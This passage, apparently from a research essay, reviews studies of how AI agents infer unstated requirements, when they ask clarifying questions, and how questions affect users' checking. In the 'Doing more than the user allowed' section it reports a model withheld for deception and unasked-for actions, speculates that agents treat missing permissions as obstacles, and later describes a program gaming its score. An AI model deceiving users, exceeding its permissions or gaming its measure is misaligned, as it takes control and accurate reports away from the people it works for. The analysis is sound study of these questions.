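| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 3.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 18.8 |
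| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 9.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 6.3 |

Success fell by 53 to 67 percentage points between the full condition and the first delivery in the partial one. After four deliveries, it was still 16 to 47 points lower. (Four smaller models mostly failed even with full instructions, so their results reveal little about missing ones.)

The drop in success rate overstates the loss, because missing one requirement out of five counts as a failure. Kimi-K3 met an average of 4.6 requirements per task with full instructions and 3.4 on its first delivery with partial ones, a loss of about a quarter, while its success rate fell by more than two thirds. The set also probably leans towards tasks where partial instructions hurt, because one of the AI agents that built the tasks had to confirm that each one separated the full condition from the partial one,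 although it could accept tasks that agents solved through legitimate investigation. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents fail ordinary users.

On the first delivery, the leading models' *score*, the share of requirements met, was 15.7 to 34.1 points higher when they treated the instruction as evidence than when they executed it literally. This gap is well beyond chance, since the scores of two models that Liu and colleagues ran three times varied by at most 4.3 points. But the literal prompt is an artificial control that few people would give a coding agent. It forbids the agent from using the project's records to infer anything the user hasn't asked for, and from fixing unrelated defects "even when fixing them would improve the project". The result is good evidence that inference helps, but an agent that already infers a fair amount by default would gain less.

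Agents were worse at inferring requirements for research tasks than for software tasks. On their first partial delivery, the leading models achieved 56–81% of their full-condition score on software tasks, but only 30–66% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a missed software requirement often shows up when the agent runs the program, whereas nothing crashes if an experiment lacks a proper control. The wrong anniversary date is more like the research case, because every booking would go through and the agent would discover the mistake only by reading the family calendar.

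TiGanEval also guarantees that the missing information is somewhere in the project, but in real work it may not be. In the SWE-chat sessions that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent could have inferred only about half of the useful later requirements. Some of that half became apparent only from errors during the session, so an agent that read every file before starting would have found fewer.

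None of the twelve models was a Claude or a Gemini, and OpenAI has since replaced its models in that group. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna all came out in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz covered the release of another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that November in *AI #195*. Newer models may well score higher, but GPT-6 Sol was among the models that silently chose one reading in Xu and colleagues' database tests, so the weakness has probably not disappeared.

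### Why the agents missed the evidence

Liu and colleagues read 100 failed attempts from the partial condition, drawn from all twelve models, and assigned each a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The agent made up its own rule and kept to it although the project documented another | 25% |
| A run printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it | 21% |
| The agent fixed the case the user reported but not the rule behind it | 11% |
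| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10% |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5% |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4% |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24% |

The first five causes, which make up 72%, all involve mishandling evidence. In many of these cases the agent already had the evidence, so giving it more to read might not have helped. Taking the user too literally explains only the 10% in the fourth row. Agents failed far more often by trusting their own idea of what the project needed. A user would find such an agent harder to predict than one that did as it was told.

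In one task, a simulated project owner called Marek wanted a script that compared a company's services with their declared settings every night and listed the differences for the morning operator. His instruction stated one of the five requirements, and GPT-5.6-Luna met only that one on its first delivery. Marek then complained that the same problem appeared in several open records. Luna checked records of old runs that it hadn't consulted before and changed how the script identified a continuing problem. This also fixed how records close, which nobody had mentioned, and Luna met all five requirements by its fourth delivery.

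GPT-5.6-Sol started ahead, with two requirements met, and ended with the same two. It removed the symptom Marek reported, but another symptom of the same fault appeared in the next review. It then delivered unchanged work twice.

Complaints often did not lead to a prompt fix. The leading models fixed between 37% and 59% of the requirements behind a complaint by the next delivery, and they fixed at most 18% of the remaining requirements before anyone complained. When a model failed to fix a reported requirement in either of the next two deliveries, it could meet the same requirement under full instructions in 84% of cases. So the models could mostly do the work, but had trouble inferring a rule about all orders from a complaint such as "this order was charged twice".

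Planning first didn't solve this. Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan in a separate phase before they could edit anything. During that phase, the models could read, run experiments and question the user. The success rate stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The drops were three tasks and two tasks, so planning may not have hurt success, but it clearly didn't help. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

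The planning agents had only one delivery and did no better, which also helps rule out the explanation that agents with four deliveries do poorly on the first because they hand in rough work and wait for comments. However, nobody reviewed the plans, so this experiment doesn't test what made plans useful in SWE-chat, where developers read them and stopped the agent.

### Doing more than the user allowed

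An agent can also be too willing to act on what it thinks the user needs. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for further directions.

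Neither article describes the tests in any detail, so it is unclear whether the extra actions were attempts to finish the user's task or served some other aim. This matters for deciding what went wrong. If the model had misread the users' goals, better inference would help. If it had understood their goals and opened an app it had no permission to use because that was the quickest way to achieve them, better inference could make the problem worse by giving it more reasons to press on. I speculate that this second problem occurred in some cases, because an agent trained to finish long tasks without help also learns to get past obstacles, and a missing permission looks much like any other obstacle.

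Deception makes overreach more dangerous because people can't undo actions they don't know about. An agent that books a non-refundable room has made an expensive mistake even if it reports the booking, but if it hides the booking, the daughter may book a second room.

Ji and colleagues found that less capable agents also overreach when given vague instructions. TiGanEval would miss much of this because its score counts only the requirements met. An unwanted extra change lowers the score only if it breaks one of the five requirements.

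### What developers tell their models

In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret what users want neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them.

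OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, concentrates on what could go wrong. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) discusses an assistant that misunderstands its task and deletes a user's files. To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions where appropriate. It should also limit side effects and stay within bounds. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI expects models working as agents to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". When instructions from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of those with higher authority.

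Microsoft's draft sets the strictest limits of the three. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document about keeping humans in control, meant to guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

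The three companies' guidance partly addresses different questions. Suppose an agent working on the payment module needs the payment company's records to tell which orders have gone through, but has no access to them. Anthropic's guidance helps it recognise that the owner wants each order charged only once. OpenAI's would make it careful about a step that moves customers' money. Microsoft's rule tells it to stop and leave the module unfinished because it lacks access. An agent could follow all three at once. It is harder to decide what to do when the agent has access to the records but nobody has said whether it may use them.

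Published rules also don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI's advice about side effects and clarifying questions was almost a year old when GPT-6.1 Astra failed the company's tests. The advice still gave OpenAI a standard to judge the model by, which is probably why it is worth having even when training doesn't produce that behaviour.

### Goals and permissions

Much of the conflict between inference and obedience goes away if an agent separates what the user is trying to achieve from what the user has allowed it to do. The table applies this distinction to the payment example.

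| Possible action | Would the owner want the result? | Has the owner allowed it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the request logs | Yes | Yes, if they are part of the project the owner shared |
| Check for an earlier charge before retrying | Yes | Yes, as part of the module |
| Complete a paid order without a second payment | Yes | Probably, but the agent should report the change, since the owner asked it to "pay again" |
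| Refund customers who have already paid twice | Almost certainly | No |
| Switch to another payment company | Possibly | No |

The agent can prevent every future double charge without doing anything in the last two rows. In Marek's task, the agent could edit only one file with any content and had been told to leave another alone, but it could still find and meet the four unstated requirements within those limits. TiGanEval's low success rates are therefore no reason to give agents more freedom to act, since the agents had enough freedom and used the evidence badly.

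The instructions for TiGanEval's literal condition show what happens when a limit on what the agent may do is also applied to how it interprets the request. They say that "Broader motivation does not authorize additional work to make the whole project successful." This is a sensible rule about permission, and it would stop the agent from issuing refunds. But the same prompt also bars the agent from using the owner's broader motivation to work out what the requested module has to do, so the owner ends up with a retry that charges customers twice.

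In principle, an assistance game makes the separation unnecessary. If the daughter wants the agent to consult her before it spends money, that wish is part of her objective, so an agent that learns her objective will learn to consult her. But the agent uses the same reasoning to estimate what she wants and when she wants to be consulted, so the two estimates tend to be wrong together. If it mistakes the anniversary weekend for a family holiday, it may confidently book four rooms and just as confidently conclude that she would want it to go ahead. A spending limit she sets herself still applies when the agent has misunderstood everything else.

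People can also want a result and still want to make the decision themselves. The daughter might have picked the same hotel as the agent and still be annoyed that it charged her card without her consent.

One weakness of this separation is that people leave permissions out of their requests for the same reasons they leave out everything else. "Plan a weekend away" surely allows the agent to look at hotel websites, and probably to read the daughter's calendar if she has connected it. It is unclear whether the agent may email her brother about the date. A password in her inbox gives the agent the ability to open an account, but not the right to. The agent therefore still has to interpret what it is allowed to do, and it can be wrong about that just as it can be wrong about hotels.

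One way to limit the damage is to let the agent use its inferences about the goal to restrict its permissions but not to expand them. Suppose the daughter has a standing rule that the agent may send booking confirmations to all the guests. If it learns that the weekend is a surprise, it should hold back the confirmation to her parents. But it should not exceed her £600 limit because it infers that she would be so pleased with a particular hotel. In the refunds example, the agent should list the affected customers and leave the payments to someone who can authorise them, even if it seems obvious that the owner would approve.

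This rule can make the agent miss a good option. Suppose it finds the ideal room at eleven at night and the hotel will hold it until midnight for a £20 deposit, but the daughter is asleep and has said nothing about deposits. An agent that follows the rule loses the room, and she may be annoyed in the morning. Relaxing the rule whenever the agent is confident would bring back the original problem, because it may also be confident when it is wrong. It would be better for her to grant a small permission in advance, such as up to £50 for refundable deposits, which takes one sentence and covers every later trip. But she would have to think of it beforehand, or the agent would have to raise it while she is still awake.

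## When the system asks a question first

To ask the daughter about the deposit before she goes to bed, the agent has to judge that the question is worth her time. People make this judgement all the time in conversation. If she tells her brother to book "the hotel by the harbour", he may ask "The one with the blue door?" and wait for her to say yes. In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called this process *grounding*. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is That Clear?* that people ask, answer and acknowledge until they understand one another well enough for their current purpose. A friend who only wants to hear about the trip doesn't need to know exactly which hotel she means, but her brother does because he is about to pay for it. Zheng and colleagues also cite a finding by Shaikh and others that language models do far less grounding than people and tend to carry on as if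 it had already happened.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent has a chance p of misreading the request, a misreading costs the user L minutes, and answering a question costs c minutes. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the user spends c minutes for certain, and some chance p′ of a mistake may remain. The agent should therefore ask when

(p − p′)L > c.

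If the answer settles the matter, p′ is 0 and the rule becomes p > c/L. When redoing the work takes ten minutes and answering takes one, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. The table applies the rule to invented cases in which answering takes one minute.

| Question | Chance of a mistake without asking | Chance after the answer | Minutes lost to a mistake | Expected minutes saved | Ask? |
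| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just the parents, or the whole family? | 30% | 0% | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| The same, after her messages have nearly settled it | 5% | 0% | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| The same, before a booking with no refund | 5% | 0% | 300 | 15 | Yes |
| Coast or city, before she has seen either? | 30% | 28% | 10 | 0.2 | No |

In the third case, the agent can't undo the action, so the 300 minutes stand for money she can't get back. In the fourth, she hasn't formed a preference yet, so the agent would learn very little from her answer.

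A question can also be informative without being useful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice. *CLEAT* defines the value of a question as the expected result if the agent asks, including the burden of asking, minus the expected result if it proceeds without asking now. An agent that proceeds can still ask later, so a question it would soon have asked anyway adds little. The value also depends on the agent's skill, because an agent that ignores the answer gains nothing from it.

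A question may take more than one minute to resolve. If the daughter is asleep, the work may stop until morning, unless the agent can get on with another part of it. Someone who runs ten agents at once also has to remember what each one was doing. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a test of how agents clarify requests, accounts for this by giving its user a limited amount of patience, and every question or proposal uses up some of it.

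A better model gives the agent good reason to ask less, just as it gives the user good reason to say less. If a new model cuts the chance of misreading the daughter's request from 30% to 5%, the agent should go ahead where it previously should have asked. She is better off on average, but one trip in twenty is now wrong, whereas none was when the agent asked first.

### Several questions in a row

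The rule considers one question at a time, but an answer can make the next question more useful. A shop assistant who asks "Who is it for?" can't choose a present from the answer alone, but can use it to decide what to ask next. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of how to act when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the task the user has in mind and how much of it they have worked out. The AI system sees only the conversation. At each turn it can send another message, which changes what it knows, or end the conversation and start the task.

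The test covers shopping, professional work and computer tasks. In one example, the user says "I need something to keep him busy" and wants a particular toy excavator. A language model plays the user, who becomes more specific during the conversation. After each turn, the researchers ask the assistant, in a separate conversation, to rank 15 candidate tasks. Choosing at random would put the right one first about 7% of the time.

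With vague opening requests like this one, 14 models averaged 22% for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer tasks. Lack of skill doesn't explain the shopping result, because the same models all scored between 81% and 88% on the shopping tasks when fully specified. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after one or two turns. One of the scores in the test was

1.5 × rank − 0.02 × number of turns,

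where rank runs from 0, if the right task is last, to 1, if it is first. Moving the right task up by one place is therefore worth about five extra turns, so by this measure GPT-5.4 gave up far too soon. Dai and colleagues ran every model with its reasoning switched off or at the lowest setting, which probably lowered the scores.

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people take the assistant's role for five products, with more concrete opening requests. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the median model and 37% for the best one. The lead over the best model could easily be chance in a sample this small. When the models were given the people's conversations to read, the median model identified the right product 49.5% of the time, about as often as the people had, so the models could draw the right conclusion from a good conversation but were poor at conducting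 one.

### Why models seldom ask

Claude Code rarely stopped to ask the user anything in the SWE-chat sessions. Website-building agents seem to be even more reluctant. *InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models deliberately flawed descriptions of websites, and each model asked, on average, between 0.01 and 0.94 times per site.

One likely reason is the way developers train models. If raters judge each reply by itself, a complete itinerary looks more helpful than a question. Suppose a rater gives a correct itinerary 1 point, a wrong one 0, and a question 0.3. A model with a 70% chance of guessing correctly earns an average of 0.7 by answering at once, so training discourages questions. If the reward came at the end of the conversation, asking first could earn a full point, minus perhaps 0.1 for the user's time, which is more than the 0.7 for guessing.

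Tests of AI systems create a similar incentive. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests for agents supply complete instructions and score only the result, so a lucky guess about a missing requirement scores as well as asking about it. Lucky guesses can be common. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang and colleagues) reports that on one medical test, a fairly small model answered 60–70% of cases correctly from the incomplete information it started with.

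Models also misjudge how much information they lack. Huang and colleagues asked models how many more facts they would need to solve a problem. On logic problems that required two, the models guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They often stopped asking before they had enough information, and telling them the right number only slightly improved their choice of what to ask. Stopping early did much more harm than a bad first question, since models that started badly but kept looking for relevant facts did almost as well as those that started with the right question.

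### Training models to ask

If models learn from rewards that ignore the rest of the conversation, the obvious remedy is to include it. A method by Zhang, Knox and Choi has raters judge a reply by how later turns go, and CollabLLM, a training method from 2025, rewards a model for what its replies lead to. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for the information its questions obtain, which could encourage it to ask the question about airlines.

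Rewarding an agent for questions that come before a success can reward useless questions, because the agent might have succeeded without asking. In *CLEAT*, Huang and colleagues estimate what a question is worth by running the same conversation multiple times with and without it, keeping the simulated user's hidden goal the same, and comparing the average results. These estimates train a small controller to predict which questions are worth asking, and the same runs train the agent to use the answers. The researchers repeat the comparison during training because a question loses value if the agent gets better at managing without it and gains value if the agent gets better at using the answer.

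With a small model, Qwen3-4B, this method had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On a travel-planning test, it beat the next best method by 13.2 percentage points. The agent also improved when the controller was removed after training, so it had learned something about asking questions on its own. However, the method needs a simulated user who can repeat the same conversation many times with the same goal, and a fixed procedure that lists what to ask about. Real users are unlikely to repeat conversations this way, and the list may omit the most important question.

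Dai and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on their shopping task by trial and error. After training, it identified the right product 23.6% of the time, up from 15.2%, and took one turn fewer on average. The share of conversations in which it was wrong but confident fell from 53% to 19%, while the share in which it was wrong and unsure rose from 32% to 58%. This change may be more valuable to users than the gain in accuracy, because an agent that is unsure when it is wrong can warn them before it buys anything.

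### Are the questions any good?

Early results with coding agents were encouraging. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 reports of software problems, leaving out important details, and had GPT-4o play a user who had the full report. Models rarely asked it anything unless the prompt required them to. When they had to ask, they solved up to 74% more problems than with the shortened report alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full report. Some of the gain may have come from an unrealistically helpful user, who also knew which files needed changing. The extra information didn't always help. Qwen 3 Coder learned the files' locations from the user in about 19% of cases, but tended to search for them anyway.

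HiL-Bench is harder because the agent discovers most of the gaps only as it works. Trinh and colleagues took 300 database and software tasks and hid three to five necessary pieces of information in each. For example, a database question might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about one of the hidden gaps. The test measures *recall*, the share of gaps the agent asks about, and *precision*, the share of its questions that concern a gap, and combines them as

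Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. The table shows how often three models from early 2026 solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
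| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

Much of this drop occurs because the chances of asking about each gap multiply. If an agent asks about each gap 61% of the time and the gaps are independent, it asks about all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. With three attempts, there is a 36% chance that at least one attempt covers all four, which is close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks. The test is also harder than ordinary work, where many guesses would be right, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve by guessing.

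Trinh and colleagues also show why an agent can't ask all its questions at the start. Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it could read a database task and ask questions but couldn't look at the database. Most of the gaps became apparent only when it examined the data.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily lead to better work. In InteractWeb-Bench, GPT-4.1-mini asked the most questions, almost one per site, and met 29% of the requirements (weighted by difficulty). Qwen3.6-Plus hardly ever asked and met the most, 39%. Differences in skill at building websites probably explain much of this gap. But fewer than 40% of each model's questions uncovered a hidden requirement.

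*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Simulated people of different ages and backgrounds rephrased 74 web tasks, often leaving out requirements or adding conditions. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the person had left out, while 53% were about one already stated and 23% were about neither.

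Asking about something the user has already stated is sometimes useful. When people had asked to review an action first, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. An agent about to send a job offer should probably check, even if the instructions are clear. So the 53% includes some questions users wanted.

Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. The share of requirements it met on the rephrased requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%, which could be chance. When it received the original, complete instructions for tasks such as bookings, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%, which is just about within the range of chance. The simulated users' answers partly explain these results, because 78% of their answers in the main experiment added details that were not in the task. In one case, an agent asked which year a trip was for. All four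 simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four attempts failed. The attempt with the original request passed without a question.

Real people also make up answers when they have none, so this isn't purely a flaw in the simulation. But it means we can't use the experiment to estimate how much good questions would help real users. Asking questions could also have helped only to a limited extent. Of the cases where rephrasing lowered the score, only 17% lost points solely because of requirements the person had never mentioned. In 60%, the agent acted on what the person said and still got something wrong.

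### When the user is wrong about the system

A user can also leave something out because they are wrong about what the system will do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay their rent, expecting it to schedule the payment for the end of the month and use their credit card. The chatbot pays at once from their current account, which leaves them overdrawn and facing fees they can't pay. The chatbot has achieved the stated goal, "the rent is paid", but not the user's whole goal.

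Asking "Do you have any other requirements?" might not prevent this, because the user thinks the date and the card are too obvious to mention. Asking what they expect to happen is more likely to help. The same applies to the daughter if she believes that "booking" a room only reserves it. The agent could tell her that it is about to pay a non-refundable £240 and ask whether that is what she intended. She can answer that even if she doesn't suspect a misunderstanding.

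Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether models could uncover such goals in five kinds of planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks. Each model received the true starting position, the stated goals and the plan the person expected it to follow, and had to list all the person's goals. The plan was based on a false belief about the starting position, but it contained clues to the unstated goals. None of the models asked a question, though the instructions did little to encourage it. In a second experiment, the models had to write questions, and another model, playing the user, answered them.

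The results were mixed. Gemma-4-26B's share of completely correct answers on the block puzzles rose from 13% to 42% with one wording of the instructions and from 11% to 47% with another. Qwen3.5-27B's share on puzzles about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37% with the first wording. After asking questions, it more often added goals the user didn't have. The simulated user also gave some false answers and sometimes just listed the hidden goals, so the gains are weak evidence of how well the models reasoned. A real assistant would have a harder job because it wouldn't start with a complete description of the plan the user has in mind.

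### What questions do to the person who answers them

The studies described so far measured whether questions improve the agent's work. Zheng and colleagues examined how questions affect the way users check that work. They recruited 180 people online and assigned half to an assistant that asked questions and half to one that didn't. Each person worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing a flat, planning a night in New York or buying a smart lock.

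Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference that the person could choose. For the lock, one part required installation within a week and let the person choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it. In the question condition, the assistant asked about two of the three preferences before it answered. When it asked no questions, it chose the preferences at random.

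The researchers' system assembled each answer from paragraphs that language models had written in advance. Each person received one answer that met every requirement and two that each violated one. The faulty answers still followed any preference the person had expressed. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a lock they could install but that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on screen, so people could find every violation by comparing the answer with the list. They could then accept the answer or ask for changes.

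| Type of answer | Accepted unchanged, no questions | Accepted unchanged, after questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All answers | 46% | 60% |
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better (5.4 out of 7, against 4.9) and were more satisfied. They also felt less need to double-check and spent an average of 55 seconds reading an answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

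After the system asked questions, acceptance rose by about as much for correct answers (15 points) as for faulty ones (13 points). The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer, without making them much worse at telling good answers from bad. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the answers fitted people's preferences better. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%. People also described the planted violation in only 30% of faulty answers after questions, compared with 38% without them, but that difference could be due to chance.

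People accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the violation was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 43% when it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, close to the 39% in the group that was asked no questions. They also described the violation less often when it was in a part they had discussed (23%, against 37%).

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is grounding. Once the assistant has asked about installation and visibly used the answer, the matter feels settled, although the exchange covered only who would install the lock, not when it would arrive. The second is personalisation. People read a paragraph less critically when it follows their own choice, because it looks like a good fit. The researchers also suggest that people may have read faster because the questions had already introduced the topic, but this alone wouldn't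 explain why people felt less need to check.

The experiment can't separate the effects of grounding and personalisation, because the assistant also personalised every part it asked about. To separate them, a further study could ask people questions and then ignore their answers, or match their preferences without asking. Zheng and colleagues expect both effects to contribute, and the two occur together when someone uses an existing assistant.

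The decisions were also imaginary, and people may check more carefully when they are spending their own money. Two thirds of the answers contained a fault, which is probably far more than most people encounter in practice. The questions never concerned the stated requirements, so they could not have prevented the planted faults. In real use, good questions should prevent some faults. At the acceptance rates in this study, they would have to prevent a quarter of all faulty answers to keep the number of faulty answers people accept from rising (0.75 × 52% = 39%).

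The rule for asking also has to account for this effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the daughter's itinerary breaks one of her stated requirements, and that answering a question makes her 13 percentage points more likely to accept it anyway. If the mistake would take ten minutes to fix, the extra expected loss is only 0.13 minutes. If the booking is nonrefundable and the mistake is as bad for her as losing 300 minutes, the extra expected loss is 3.9 minutes. In that case, a question about forward-facing seats that saves her two minutes would do more harm than good if the agent asked it just before paying.

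The agent can avoid most of this problem by doing more of the checking itself. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems take extra care over the topics they have asked about, since users are likely to take less. They also suggest showing which requirements the system has checked and which parts of the answer only reflect the user's preferences. For the daughter, the agent could note under the hotel that it is on the coast, as she chose, and within her £600 limit, but that nobody has confirmed the anniversary date.

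## Finding out what one wants by seeing results

Even if an agent checks its weekend plan against every requirement the daughter has stated, the plan may be one she no longer wants. Suppose she asked for busy days. When she sees a castle, a boat trip and a concert planned for one Saturday, she may realise that her parents would rather spend most of the day on a bench by the sea.

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that plans don't determine what people do. In Ram and colleagues' summary, a plan is a resource that people draw on, and depart from as circumstances unfold. One of Suchman's examples is a canoeist who studies some rapids from above and plans a route between the rocks. The plan helps the canoeist start from a good position, but once in the water, the canoeist has to respond to the current. Bratman's planners later fill in details they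 left open, while Suchman's canoeist also drops details that seemed settled, as the daughter does with her busy days.

Suchman also watched people use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The machine could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and it interpreted each one as a step in a plan its designers had written. When people misunderstood the task, the machine could keep giving instructions for something they weren't doing. A modern agent has far more information, but it makes a similar mistake if it treats the first request as a fixed description of what the user wants.

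### Intentmaking

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, followed 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 experiments in three months with AlphaEvolve. This system writes programs to solve mathematical problems, scores them, and builds new attempts from the best ones. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluation function that calculates the scores. A run can take days and produce tens of thousands of programs. The paper uses *intentmaking* for discovering, framing and refining a goal by interacting with an AI system, and *sensemaking* for its counterpart, working out what the results mean.

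In one example of this cycle from the study, a mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible (the higher-dimensional version of flat cuts). AlphaEvolve easily found a solution with a fairly obvious number of cuts, then kept trying new ideas without improving on it. A team member worked out that it was stuck because the score didn't distinguish near misses from other failures. The mathematician suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. The team member then proposed a high penalty for each missed edge.

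A simple version of the revised score, where lower is better, is

score = number of cuts + p × number of missed edges.

Suppose the shape has 200 edges. If p is 0.05, five cuts that miss two edges score 5.1 and beat a complete solution with six cuts, which scores 6, so the system would return a solution that covers only 99% of the edges. If p is 1.5, the same five cuts score 8 and lose. Whenever p is above 1, the best score belongs to a complete solution, because one more cut can fix a missed edge and adds less to the score than the penalty does. The penalty also gives AlphaEvolve a direction for improvement, since missing nine edges now scores better than missing ten.

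The mathematician's aim stayed the same in this exchange, and only the measure of progress changed. Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish learning about the mathematical problem from learning how AlphaEvolve behaves, and many of their examples concern AlphaEvolve's behavior. One program raised its score by creating a new type of list and changing what "length" meant for it. The user then had to close the loophole, but their goal hadn't changed. The study is therefore better evidence that people need several attempts to express a goal to a machine than that their goals change.

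The mathematicians adapted by putting less effort into the first description. One found it easier to see the system's guess and then correct it. This was practical because a quick test stage let them inspect a few results before starting a long run. Participants typically ran many short experiments before multi-day ones.

Nielsen, in *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, divides such a goal into three layers, which are the broad ambition, the criteria for judging success, and the form of the goal that the system can optimise. In the hyperplane example, only the lower layers changed. Nielsen expects the lessons to carry over to work such as planning an advertising campaign. They probably do to some extent, but AlphaEvolve's users could have a computer score thousands of candidates and had no strict limits on computing costs. The daughter can compare ten itineraries, but her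 parents will only go on one. Bäuerle and colleagues also expect fields where results are harder to verify to need different tools.

### Showing a candidate and showing an interpretation

Most of the 198 systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed rely on the user to accept, reject or change a candidate or an intermediate version. Ram and colleagues found this approach for all three kinds of missing detail. It suits an indeterminate detail such as "coast or city?", but it can waste time when the user already has an answer. For example, the daughter shouldn't have to reject three expensive hotels to convey a £600 limit.

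When a user reacts to a finished result, the system has to infer the reason. A user who rejects a harbour hotel might object to the price, the stairs or the sea. If the system displays its interpretation ("quiet, near the water, under £150 a night"), she can correct the part that is wrong, and the correction can apply to every later suggestion.

Many of the systems store some record of what the user wants, but few let people use that record as a tool. Stylette shows its interpretation by turning a styling goal for a web page into properties and values that the user can inspect and apply. Two prototypes from 2025 go further. *AI-Instruments*, by Riche and colleagues, turns prompts for image generation into on-screen objects that people can reuse, and shows several interpretations of an ambiguous request side by side. *IntentTagger*, by Gmeiner and colleagues, breaks a request for presentation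 slides into small labels that people can add or change separately. In a study of each prototype, 12 participants valued being able to express a vague idea and refine it in pieces. Studies this small can show how people work with such tools, but can't establish how much better the results are.

Almost none of the 198 systems distinguish a tentative wish from a commitment. "Maybe somewhere by the sea?" and "It has to be by the sea" would have the same effect. Ram and colleagues suggest that a system could respond to a tentative wish with a preview and act only on a firm one. The user's commitment is separate from the system's confidence. An agent might be certain that the daughter is thinking about Whitby while she is still far from choosing it.

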